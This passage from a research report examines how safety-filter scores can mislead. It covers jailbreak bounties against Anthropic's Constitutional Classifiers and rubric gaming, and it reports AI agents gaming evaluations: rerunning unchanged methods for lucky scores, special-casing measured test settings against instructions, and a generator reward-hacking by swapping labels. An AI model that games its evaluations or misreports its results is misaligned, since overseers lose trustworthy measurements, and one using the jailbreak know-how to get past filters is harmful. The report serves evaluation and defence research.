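One likely cause is that the classifiers partly learned to recognise datasets. Another classifier could tell which dataset an example came from 96.6% of the time. Since eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right. This can't be the whole explanation, because the drop was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed harmful and harmless examples. Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but the AUROC barely changed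 because the classifier could rely on other features.

A filter and a test set from the same generator could also share regularities of this kind. But leaving out a dataset also removes its subjects, attack methods and labelling rules. The drops of 1 to 25 points therefore measure everything a source contributes, not just its author's habits.

Kawasaki and Lee found a larger effect with a similar classifier, though on fewer examples. The classifier's AUROC averaged 0.94 when training and test data came from the same dataset and 0.58 when they came from different ones. One of their datasets also shows how authorship could mislead a filter. It contained only attack emails from a competition, so they had a language model rewrite each email without the attack to create harmless examples. The classifier trained on these emails scored 0.99 on others from the same set but 0.54 to 0.59 on the other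 three datasets. It may have learned to tell rewritten emails from originals, although the narrow subject matter could also explain the result.

Two studies of synthetic training data give better evidence that patterns in a generator's output affect a filter's scores. Ilin and colleagues trained a filter on a million model-written queries, and its F1 on ToxicChat was 0.55. When they kept only the synthetic queries that resembled real ToxicChat queries, F1 rose to 0.77.

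Lakara and colleagues had one model write unsafe queries while another tried to tell them from real ones, and they revised the writer's instructions to make its queries harder to distinguish. Compared with using data from a single pass of the writer, this raised the filters' scores on real queries. The average F1 for the harmful and harmless classes rose from 0.86 to 0.92 for prompt injections and from 0.45 to 0.66 for off-topic questions, although the off-topic test was small. In both studies, the filters did better on real text when the synthetic data looked more like it. Neither study reports a matching score on tests written by the same model that wrote the synthetic data, so they don't show how much that model's writing habits would inflate such a score.

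Training a filter on the attacks that are hardest for it to classify doesn't necessarily help. Ilin and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on examples that were hard for their filter, then trained the filter on 10,000 of the generator's new prompts. F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on ToxicChat but rose on the other three benchmarks. A measure that doesn't depend on the threshold improved on ToxicChat, so the filter may have needed only a new threshold. After two more rounds, in which they rewarded the generator for prompts that the filter got wrong, both measures were below their starting point. The generator had learned to earn its reward by writing harmless prompts when asked for harmful ones, and vice versa, so the filter was trained on wrong labels.

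### The missing experiment

Isolating the effect of authorship would require testing a filter on attacks written by the model that wrote it and on attacks written by other models, with the same instructions and matched difficulty. One way would be to test each of several filters on every model's attacks. No such experiment on a safety filter appears to have been published. Mazza and Levi came fairly close by using synthetic and human-curated test sets, but one set may be harder than the other.

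The nearest equivalent is a test of models that act as judges. *RankJudge* (2026) is a benchmark that ranks 21 models by how well they judge pairs of model-written conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations in the published set. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.7 write a second set from the same source documents, with the same prompts and quality checks. On this second set, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other judges' ranks did not change much.

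This is good evidence that authorship alone can matter. The size of the effect is less clear, because the second set had only 131 pairs, and a small change in score may move a judge several places in the ranking.

*PADMÉ* (2026) shows why difficulty has to be matched. Three models judged the work of AI agents, some of which ran on the same model as the judge. One judge was 9.1 points more accurate on its own model's work than on other agents' work, another was 0.6 points less accurate, and the third was 15.7 points less accurate. The researchers attribute these differences mainly to difficulty, because they had not assigned the agents to tasks at random.

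One way to match difficulty is to have a model rewrite real attacks while keeping their meaning. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) did this with 200 posts from the forum 4chan that an automated moderation filter had labelled harmful. The filter still labelled 184 of them harmful after the rewriting. The researchers found no significant difference in how language models handled the 184 originals and their rewritten versions. For a test of filters, however, the 16 discarded posts would matter most. The filter may have missed harm that was still there, or the rewriting may have removed it, and only a person reading the posts could tell.

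Model-written attacks can also be harder to catch than human-written ones. *NodeSyn* (2026) describes a method that makes synthetic queries progressively riskier. In every subject area, these queries got past the tested filters more often than human-written queries or ordinary synthetic ones. A filter could therefore score lower on tests from the model that wrote it than on tests written by people, if the model's instructions push it towards difficult cases.

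This evidence doesn't show that a shared author caused any of Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop in Young's study, or the difference between deepset and AgentDojo. The published scores for Apple's and OpenAI's filters aren't enough to estimate the effect of authorship. Authorship may account for some of the transport filter's 3-point drop on outside attacks, and for some of the 1-to-25-point drops in Fomin's comparison. Fomin's range is the best available guide to how far a filter's score can fall when the source of the attacks changes, but it comes from fixed datasets, and Fomin warns that a filter with a small drop may still be vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it.

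## What happened when people attacked a filter trained on AI-written data?

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers blocked about 95% of attacks in a large automated test. People have also spent thousands of hours attacking them. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a similar system in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak within a week. Anthropic has since redesigned the classifiers several times, but attackers have found too few serious weaknesses in any version to show how much each redesign helped.

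### From a list of topics to a filter

The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and restricted topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives the list for a filter against chemical weapons. The restricted topics cover obtaining, making and using the most dangerous chemicals. The permitted topics include school chemistry and cooking. They also include harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing, because this filter targets only chemical weapons.

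The researchers gave the list to a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It wrote queries on each topic, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any accidental refusals. The researchers made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They added ordinary harmless text and trained an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

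Adding model-written harmless examples on permitted topics improved the filter's robustness by more than 40%, probably because they clarified the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests. The filter could then block more attacks without blocking more ordinary requests.

Adding more model-written attacks to the training data did not always help. The researchers had a model invent new jailbreaks, but many of these failed to get an answer to the harmful question, and training on them made the filter worse. They left this data out of the version of the filter they tested automatically, because the harmless examples that came with it were too close to the restricted topics.

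### How separate was the automated test?

The automated test used ten chemical-weapons questions. The researchers disguised these with techniques from published work, their own red teaming and a library of text transformations. They dropped any prompt that couldn't get a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model. Because some of these techniques also appeared in the training data, the researchers built a held-out set of 5,681 attempts using only techniques that hadn't been used to augment the training data. Some of these were entirely new jailbreaks, and some targeted filtered systems specifically.

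The classifiers cut the success rate of the attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to less than 5%. Refusals of ordinary conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points, although the classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions.

This test was stronger than most that an AI system writes for its own filter, because it kept attack techniques separate from the training data and people contributed some of the attacks. The same attempts nearly always worked without the filter, so the test also showed how much the filter added. But other parts of the test were less separate from the training data.

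The test was easier for the output classifier than for the input classifier, because the held-out techniques change the request, while the answers may still look much like those in the training data. The output classifier did better on the held-out attempts than on the others. Sharma and colleagues suggest that some held-out jailbreaks also made the model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

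The test and the training data also used the same list of dangerous topics. The instructions for the model that wrote the grading criteria contained the same restricted topics as the constitution. If the constitution had omitted a dangerous topic, the training examples and the grading criteria probably would have too.

The success rate is also hard to estimate precisely from only ten questions. If the 5,681 attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point. But there were about 568 attempts per question, and some questions are harder to get answered than others. By the design-effect formula, a correlation of just 0.05 between attempts on the same question would make the 5,681 attempts only as informative as about 190 independent ones. The 95% interval for the success rate would then run from about 2% to 8%.

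The size of the test is not entirely clear either. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page accompanying the paper, gives an attack success rate of 4.4% on 10,000 synthetic prompts and doesn't mention the 5,681. If the 10,000 included the held-out attempts, the rest may have used familiar techniques. Even if all 440 successes were among the held-out attempts, the filter would still have blocked more than 92% of those.

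### Did the thresholds overlap with the test?

The researchers capped the false positive rate on two public datasets, then chose the pair of thresholds for the two classifiers that blocked the most attacks in what they call "our jailbreaking dataset". They don't say whether that dataset included the 5,681 held-out attempts.

If the researchers chose the thresholds using the same attempts they used to measure the block rate, the 95% figure is the best result available within the false positive limits rather than a fresh measurement. Reusing the attempts probably made little difference by itself, because the researchers were choosing only two numbers. If the attempts were independent, picking the best of 100 threshold pairs would raise the block rate by less than one percentage point on average. The effect could be larger if the attempts were equivalent to only 190 independent ones. The chosen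 pair would also suit this mix of attacks, and another pair might work better against a different mix.

The researchers relied on automated tests for more than the thresholds, and each choice made this way is another chance to fit the filter to the test. They filtered their training attacks after finding that poor ones lowered the automated scores. They also recommend updating the constitution when evaluations reveal a weakness, and combining jailbreaks to make a test set suitable for "hill climbing" (making repeated changes to raise a score).

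### The bounty trial and the public demonstration

People had already attacked an earlier prototype in a bounty programme. Anthropic invited 405 people, and 183 took an active part. Claude 3 Opus helped select them by scoring most of the applications for skill, effort and ethics. Participants were given ten harmful questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to all of them. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

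None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. By a stricter standard, which required detail similar to the unguarded model's, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across several reports.

But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that refuses that many requests is far harder to get past, so the result is weak evidence about a filter that people could use every day. The result also doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks of the prototype. By the rule of three, finding none in 3,000 hours is consistent with a rate of up to one per 1,000 hours.

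In the public demonstration, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, participants tried to get past a system guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight chemical-weapons questions. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

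Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. The filter thus made a universal jailbreak time-consuming, even for skilled people. The report also describes the 339 as people who had got past the filter on the first question, so the filter often failed on a single question even though attackers rarely succeeded completely.

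Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have responded to the attacks it saw. But a real attacker could keep trying for longer than a week.

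### Why a 95% block rate did not rule out a universal jailbreak

The automated test's block rate is an average over 5,681 attempts, but an attacker needs only one method that works. A universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that worked on all ten questions, would have added only ten successful attacks, less than 0.2% of the attempts. So the test could have included one and still produced a block rate of about 95%.

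The researchers checked whether any single transformation got answers to all ten questions, and none did. That result is more relevant to universal jailbreaks than the block rate is, but it covers only the transformations they tested.

Multiplying the average success rate across questions can also make a universal jailbreak look impossible, which is misleading when the attacker uses the same method on every question. If the results were independent, an attacker with a 4.4% chance on each of eight questions would have about a 1 in 70 billion chance of getting past the filter on all eight. But a method that works on one question often has a better chance on the next.

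Sharma and colleagues make a similar assumption when they estimate how much the filter would hinder someone carrying out a long scientific process. They treat each step as a separate trial with the same chance of success, and calculate that the filter makes success in a 50-step process about 100,000 times less likely. They present this model only as an illustration and acknowledge that real attackers could recover from some errors by asking again. A universal jailbreak that preserved the AI model's abilities would remove most of the filter's benefit, because it would work at nearly every step.

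The prompts that people wrote also show why block rates from different sources are hard to compare. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the bounty prompts on several versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against a helpful-only model with no filter, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. With both classifiers in place, 0.5% succeeded. The resulting block rate of 99.5% overstates the classifiers' effect, because about 84% of the prompts failed even without safeguards.

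### The rubric as a weak point

In all these trials, the researchers used a rubric to decide whether an answer was harmful enough to count. One model read several answers from a helpful-only model and listed the technical details that kept recurring. Another model then counted how many of those details appeared in an attacker's answer. In the bounty trial, an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as much as a typical unguarded answer.

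Participants learned to score well without getting much useful information. In the most successful reports, they asked about related harmless subjects or drew out very long answers, which earned points by mentioning the expected terms. Sharma and colleagues reviewed these answers and concluded that many were much less useful than their scores indicated. They thought participants had targeted the scoring, the weakest part of the system, rather than the filter.

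This fault made the filter look worse than it was, because useless answers counted as successful attacks. A rubric can also fail a correct answer that takes a different approach from the helpful-only model's and so contains few of the expected details. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric could produce both kinds of error.

For the automated test, they added a model that had to confirm that each answer addressed the original question. They also lowered the required number of details to about a quarter of the unguarded level, with a minimum of two. "Success" therefore meant something different in the automated test than in the bounty trial.

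The pass marks in the public demonstration also varied in strictness. Participants needed 4 points both on a question where an unguarded model averaged 9.6 and on one where it averaged 4.4. Jailbreaks that passed the second question averaged 4.8 points, more than the unguarded model, but on the other seven questions they averaged less. Anthropic takes the lower scores as a sign that jailbreaks make answers worse, but adds that participants usually moved on as soon as they passed, so they had little reason to seek more detail.

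The grading model sometimes refused to grade submissions because they contained harmful material. It refused about 1% of all submissions, and 10% on one question. After a refusal, most participants tried again. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions.

People still disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 soon after its release in June 2026, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Without an agreed standard for how much harmful detail an answer must contain, people can disagree about whether the same attack succeeded.

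### How much better are the later designs?

The original system used separate classifiers for requests and answers, and attackers exploited the fact that neither checked the whole exchange. In response, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the request.

The researchers then tried to reduce the computation this required. A two-stage design uses a small classifier to screen everything and a larger one to examine anything suspicious. The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity, and combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's. In a month of live traffic, this design flagged only 0.05% of requests.

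Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per query that attackers sent. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the rubric score of an unguarded model. The 95% intervals below are based on the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare, independent events vary by chance.

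| Design | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The interval for the exchange classifier covers the expected counts that could plausibly produce two events. With an expected count of 0.24, two or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time. With an expected count of 7.22, two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both counts by 226,000 queries gives an interval of 1.1 to 32.0 per million.

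Attackers found thirteen vulnerabilities in the older design and two in the exchange classifier, but the older design received three times as many queries. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about 25% of the time. The exchange classifier's true rate of vulnerabilities per query could be anywhere from about a twentieth of the older design's rate to about twice that rate.

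The two designs look even closer on universal jailbreaks. Attackers found four that got every question answered on the older design and one on the exchange classifier, or 5.8 and 4.4 per million queries respectively. The one on the exchange classifier reportedly took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 for the other four, but a single case can't show what is typical.

The three later designs taken together provide better evidence of improvement. They had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a result this favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time if nothing had improved. This is fair evidence that the later designs are more robust as a group. To reliably detect a design that halved the older design's rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, testers would need roughly 2.4 million queries on each of the two.

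These calculations assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a steady rate. One skilled person may find several, which would make the true intervals wider. The number of queries also depends on how people work, since someone with an automated tool may send thousands while another person writes ten careful ones. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so the filter influenced which queries counted.

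The contest also changed between designs. For the two-stage and final designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample questions with their rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably helped attackers, which would make the improvement more impressive. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, so participants may have reported fewer of the partial successes that count as high-risk vulnerabilities.

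Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the design had the lowest successful attack rate of any approach the company has tested. This is encouraging, but the trial was less than half as long as the public demonstration. At the demonstration's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a trial of this length would find none about 63% of the time.

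### What attackers found outside the bounty

The bounty counts leave out some of the most important failures. Participants found no jailbreak that made the two-stage design answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools. The count of five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries therefore covers only what one group of people found under one set of rewards.

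Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that US and UK government testers developed a universal jailbreak, which led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching that vulnerability.

UK AISI later developed what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack requires only feedback on whether the filter blocked each input, and it can use that feedback to find weaknesses that a fixed test misses.

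People also found faults in the software around the filter. A programming error let participants see up to 128 more tokens (pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one bounty report look at first like a universal jailbreak. A test that only scores classifiers on stored text would not reveal such an error, or a filter that had been switched off. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for 11 months of contractor conversations.

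### Using people's attacks to improve the filter

Anthropic has since added attacks from the bounty to its tests. In May 2025, it reported that a new version of the filter blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions. The new version blocked 98.3% of attacks that people had written during the bounty, so it missed these nearly six times as often, although the two sets also differed in their questions. The system from the bounty trial had blocked 93.1% of these human-written attacks, so the new version was clearly better at stopping them. It may not have improved as much on attacks that nobody had yet reported.

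Anthropic also tested whether a model could help the filter learn from people's attacks. It split about 16,000 bounty prompts by date, had a model write variations on those in the earlier half, and trained the filter on those variations. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. This is good evidence that model-written data can build on the attacks people discover. But the same participants may have used similar methods in both halves, so the benefit against new attackers could be smaller.

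Cunningham and colleagues used a stricter split for a later test of about 7,000 exchanges, which came only from people whose attacks had never been used in training. They also used this test set to choose the weights when combining two classifiers. This probably made little difference for the combination of the probe and the larger classifier, because equal weights worked nearly as well. They recommend regular attacks by people alongside synthetic tests, and warn that relying on synthetic tests alone can lead to "overfitting on limited test cases".

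## How does repeated testing inflate a score?

Developers usually test a filter more than once. They may pick the best of several versions, test one version many times, or use earlier scores to design new versions. Each of these can raise the best score without improving the filter, even on a large and representative test set, and the size of the increase depends on the practice. In each case, the increase disappears on new tests from the same source, but those tests would still have any gaps in coverage that the original tests had.

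### Picking the best of several filters

Suppose a developer trains 50 filters, each of which truly blocks 90% of attacks, and tests them all on the same 500 attacks. The standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.34 percentage points. If the filters' errors are independent, the best of the 50 scores will on average be about 2.25 standard errors above the true rate, or about 93%. The filter with that score is no better than the other 49, and on 500 new attacks it would probably score around 90%.

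This gain grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 2 points for 10 filters to 4 points for 1,000. It shrinks with the square root of the number of attacks, so using 50,000 attacks instead of 500 would reduce it from 3 points to 0.3. Near-duplicate attacks make the gain larger. If the 500 attacks came from 50 templates, with a correlation of 0.5 within each template, they would count as only about 91 independent attacks, and the best of the 50 filters would score about 96%.

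When the filters really differ, picking the top scorer still tends to get the developer a better filter, even though its score is inflated. If the filters' true block rates vary around 90% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will score about 95% but actually block a little under 94%.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this inflation the winner's curse. They simulated 50 equally good versions of an AI system answering 500 questions, and the highest score was on average 4.0 points too high. The inflation would have been about 4.9 points if the versions' errors had been independent, but some questions were hard for every version, which made the scores more alike. When they compared a system picked from 50 versions with an equally good one picked from three, the system picked from 50 scored higher in 94% of trials. A company that tries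 more versions of its filter than a competitor can therefore seem to have the better filter when the two are equal.

The effect was harder to see in real tuning. Zhang and colleagues used two automated methods to search for better prompts for 11 open models on exam questions in maths and law. The winning prompts scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a common reference. But the reference gave nearly equal weight to every prompt on the shortlist, and a winning prompt may truly be better than the average one. When they compared the winners' scores with a target that used fresh data and was suited to picking a winner, the average error was only 0.22 points. Most of the 1.0 to 3.1 point gap therefore seems to come from the choice of reference.

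### Testing one filter many times

Rerunning a fixed test on the same classifier normally gives the same score. Scores vary between runs if a model writes new attacks each time, if the protected model samples new answers, or if the grader is inconsistent.

Suppose a company releases a filter only if it blocks at least 92% of 500 newly written attacks. A filter that truly blocks 90% will pass about 7.5% of the time. If the developer can try ten times, the filter will pass at least once about 54% of the time. The average of the ten scores would still be close to 90%, so the repeated tests do no harm if the developer reports all of them, and they give a more precise estimate than one test would.

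AI agents also exploit this kind of luck. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents search for training methods that would make small open models safer. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a high score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well.

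### Designing new candidates from earlier scores

Scores can rise much further if each one helps to shape the next candidate. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrated this with an attack on competition leaderboards. Competitors have to predict hidden labels, each either 0 or 1, and the leaderboard reports how accurate each submission is. The attacker knows nothing about the problem and proceeds as follows:

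1. Submit many sets of random answers. Each is right about 50% of the time, but by luck some score a little more and some a little less.
2. Keep the submissions that did at least as well as chance, which is about half of them.
3. For each question, take the majority vote of the kept submissions as the final answer.

On a leaderboard with n labels, the kept submissions beat chance by about 0.4/√n on average, which is 0.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. This advantage is negligible in any one submission, but the advantages add up in the vote because they all favour the hidden labels, while the random errors in different submissions tend to cancel out. After k random submissions, the expected accuracy of the vote is about Φ(0.56√(k/n)), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above its mean.

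| Random submissions | Best single submission, 4,000 labels | Majority vote, 4,000 labels | Majority vote, 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.5% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81% | over 99% |

The true accuracy is 50% in every cell. In Blum and Hardt's own experiment, the leaderboard used 4,000 labels and left another 8,000 unused. The final answers were still completely random on those 8,000. Blum and Hardt ran the attack to test the Ladder, a leaderboard they had designed to reveal less to competitors.

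As long as the false gain is small, it is proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the size of the test set. Quadrupling the submissions therefore doubles the gain, and quadrupling the test set halves it. Picking the best single submission gains far less from the same number of submissions, because it discards the information in the other scores.

Ordinary tuning can inflate a filter's score in much the same way as submitting random answers. A developer tries a small change, keeps it if the score rises, and builds the next change on top. If the changes have no real effect on average, the ones the developer keeps still fit the test set slightly better than chance, and the score rises as they accumulate. This matters most for scores that count harmless cases as well as attacks, since a developer can raise a score that counts only blocked attacks by blocking more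 of everything.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, gives a limit on the inflation that holds for any strategy. Suppose a developer makes k comparisons on the same N independent tests and learns only which of two candidates scored higher each time. With 95% probability, the inflation in the final score is at most

√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln 20) / 2N)

For 50 comparisons on 500 tests, the limit is about 20 points, whereas picking the best of 50 filters inflates the score by 3 points. Gallego also proves that one strategy can inflate a score in proportion to √(k/N), so no limit that covers every strategy could be much lower.

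The limit rises with the amount of information the developer receives. A list of the attacks that got through reveals far more than a single comparison. The attacking agents in Bolloju's loop get this richer feedback. Retraining on those attacks can improve the filter, but the developer can't then use the same attacks to measure the improvement.

### Why researchers found less overfitting than theory allows

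Two large studies in 2019 looked for this inflation in benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, and found very little.

The first concerned ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that was the main benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. Researchers had repeatedly compared models on the same 50,000 images. By Gallego's formula, 1,000 comparisons on that many images could inflate a score by about 8 points. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set, which at first looks like severe overfitting.

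But the order of the models hardly changed, and the models that scored highest on the old images lost the least on the new ones. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the most recent and most heavily tuned models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they chose images whose labels more people agreed on, most of the drop disappeared. A drop on a new test set is therefore weak evidence of adaptive overfitting unless the new tests are as hard as the old ones.

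Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by studying more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. During a competition, entrants see their scores on a public part of the test set. The organisers base the final ranking on a private part, which usually comes from the same source. In most competitions the public and private scores were close, and the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

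Researchers have proposed several factors that limit this inflation. One is that competing models make similar mistakes, so testing a hundred of them creates far fewer opportunities for a lucky high score than testing a hundred unrelated models. In the example with 50 filters, a correlation of 0.75 between their scores would halve the winner's false gain, from 3 points to 1.5. Another factor is the number of possible answers. A random guess among 1,000 image categories is almost always wrong, so its score reveals very little about the correct labels.

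People's habits probably also limit the inflation. They mostly try changes they have some reason to expect will work in general, and they often use a score only to decide whether to continue with an idea. Successful methods can usually be described briefly, which leaves little room for facts about one test set. Kaggle also limits how many entries a team can submit each day.

Only some of these protections apply to safety filters. A filter usually chooses between two answers rather than 1,000, and its test set may contain a few hundred attacks, many of them near-copies. The similarity between versions should still help, since most versions of a filter share much of their training data.

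### What changes when AI agents do the tuning?

AI agents can try many more candidates than people can. Chen and colleagues report that an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Agents can also write code or instructions that treat the measured cases differently from all others, without anyone asking them to.

Gallego tested this in a setting where such shortcuts are easy to see. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 tried to speed up kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip, on 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model received the current program with detailed measurements and proposed a new version, which replaced the old one if it scored higher. After the last round, Gallego ran the winning program under a condition that the search had never measured, such as a different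 problem size or type of data.

In 53 of 65 runs, the winning program was at least 5% faster than the original on the measured settings. In 16 of those 53 (30%), the gain did not carry over to the new setting. Twelve of those 16 programs were slower than the original there or gave wrong answers, and the other four were about as fast as the original.

The most common cause was special treatment of the measured settings. In one task, all the measured cases used polynomials of degree 2. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that degree and left a slower one for the rest, so its program ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the measured cases but only 0.9 times as fast on degree 3. The instructions forbade hardcoding such values. The program met this rule by reading the degree at run time and then branching on it.

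Some failures were harder to spot. Another Opus program had no special branch, but one of its subroutines was tuned for the measured setting and used too much memory on the new one, so the program ran at about a third of the original speed. Two of the 16 failures were harmless because the hardware was already at its limit and no speedup was possible.

The settings reserved for the final check also had to stay hidden. In three tasks, the description accidentally named the reserved setting, and four winning programs contained code written for it. When Gallego removed the names and reran these tasks, the code that depended on the disclosure disappeared. One model's program was 2.3 times as fast as the original on the reserved setting when the description named it, but the program the same model wrote without the name was only 0.68 times as fast.

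The 30% is not an estimate of how often tuning would spoil a safety filter. Each search measured only a handful of settings, so a program could easily fit them. The final setting also differed in kind from the measured ones, so the result mixes adaptive overfitting with a change in distribution. Gallego used one type of chip and ran each combination of model and task once. These programs could look up which test they were facing. A trained classifier can't do that, but an agent that writes a filter's rules or instructions could list the phrases that occur in the test attacks.

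Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, saw something close to this in an agent's instructions. They took an agent based on GPT-5.5 and had three automated methods improve it on 12 difficult computing tasks, with 200 trial runs each. They then tested the results on ten further tasks. Each agent attempted every task twice, and the published percentages imply these counts:

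| | Successes on the 12 tuned tasks | Successes on the 10 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 |
| Meta Harness | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 |

GEPA, which rewrites the agent's instructions after reviewing its attempts, improved the score on the tuned tasks but lowered it on the unseen ones. The difference between 7 and 10 successes could easily be chance, so the instructions are better evidence of overfitting. They had grown from 5 lines to 103, mostly by adding lessons named after individual tasks. When Wang and colleagues added the ten new tasks to the tuning set and ran GEPA again, the score on all 22 tasks rose from 54.5% to 72.7%, and the instructions grew to 195 lines.

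RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. The researchers, who work for the company that makes it, credit this rule for the method's good results on new tasks. But Meta Harness, which has no such rule, did slightly better when only unseen tasks are counted. Meta Harness's one accepted change in the first round was a general fix to how the agent handles commands. Both results fit a simpler explanation, that general changes carry over to new tasks better than lessons about particular tasks.

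### Keeping the tests away from the agents

Chen and colleagues took much more care to prevent overfitting. Their agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and deception, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, shared their results and could see a leaderboard. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

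The agents had no permission to read the test data, which was stored under a separate user account. An agent submitted a trained model and received only an overall score for each benchmark. It knew the benchmarks' names but saw none of their examples. A monitor read the code before each run and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The main score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks. Because this mean multiplies the improvements together, a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

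For each failure, the researchers also kept back a benchmark that tested the same behaviour in a different setting, and they never mentioned it to the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this unseen benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios and scores the model's worst behaviour. For these later checks, the researchers used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so the Petri audit is the cleaner test.

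This is good evidence that agents can tune against fixed benchmarks for days and still make real improvements. The winning scores themselves may not be accurate, since each was the best of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selection biases them upwards. The agents tended to settle on similar methods, which probably limited the inflation, as with the ImageNet models. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 98% of the proposals relied on the same basic technique.

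Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When a team of agents tuned on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third. The researchers repeated this for jailbreaks with three teams, each scored on a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods, and the average change from the winning methods was close to zero on benchmarks they had not been tuned on.

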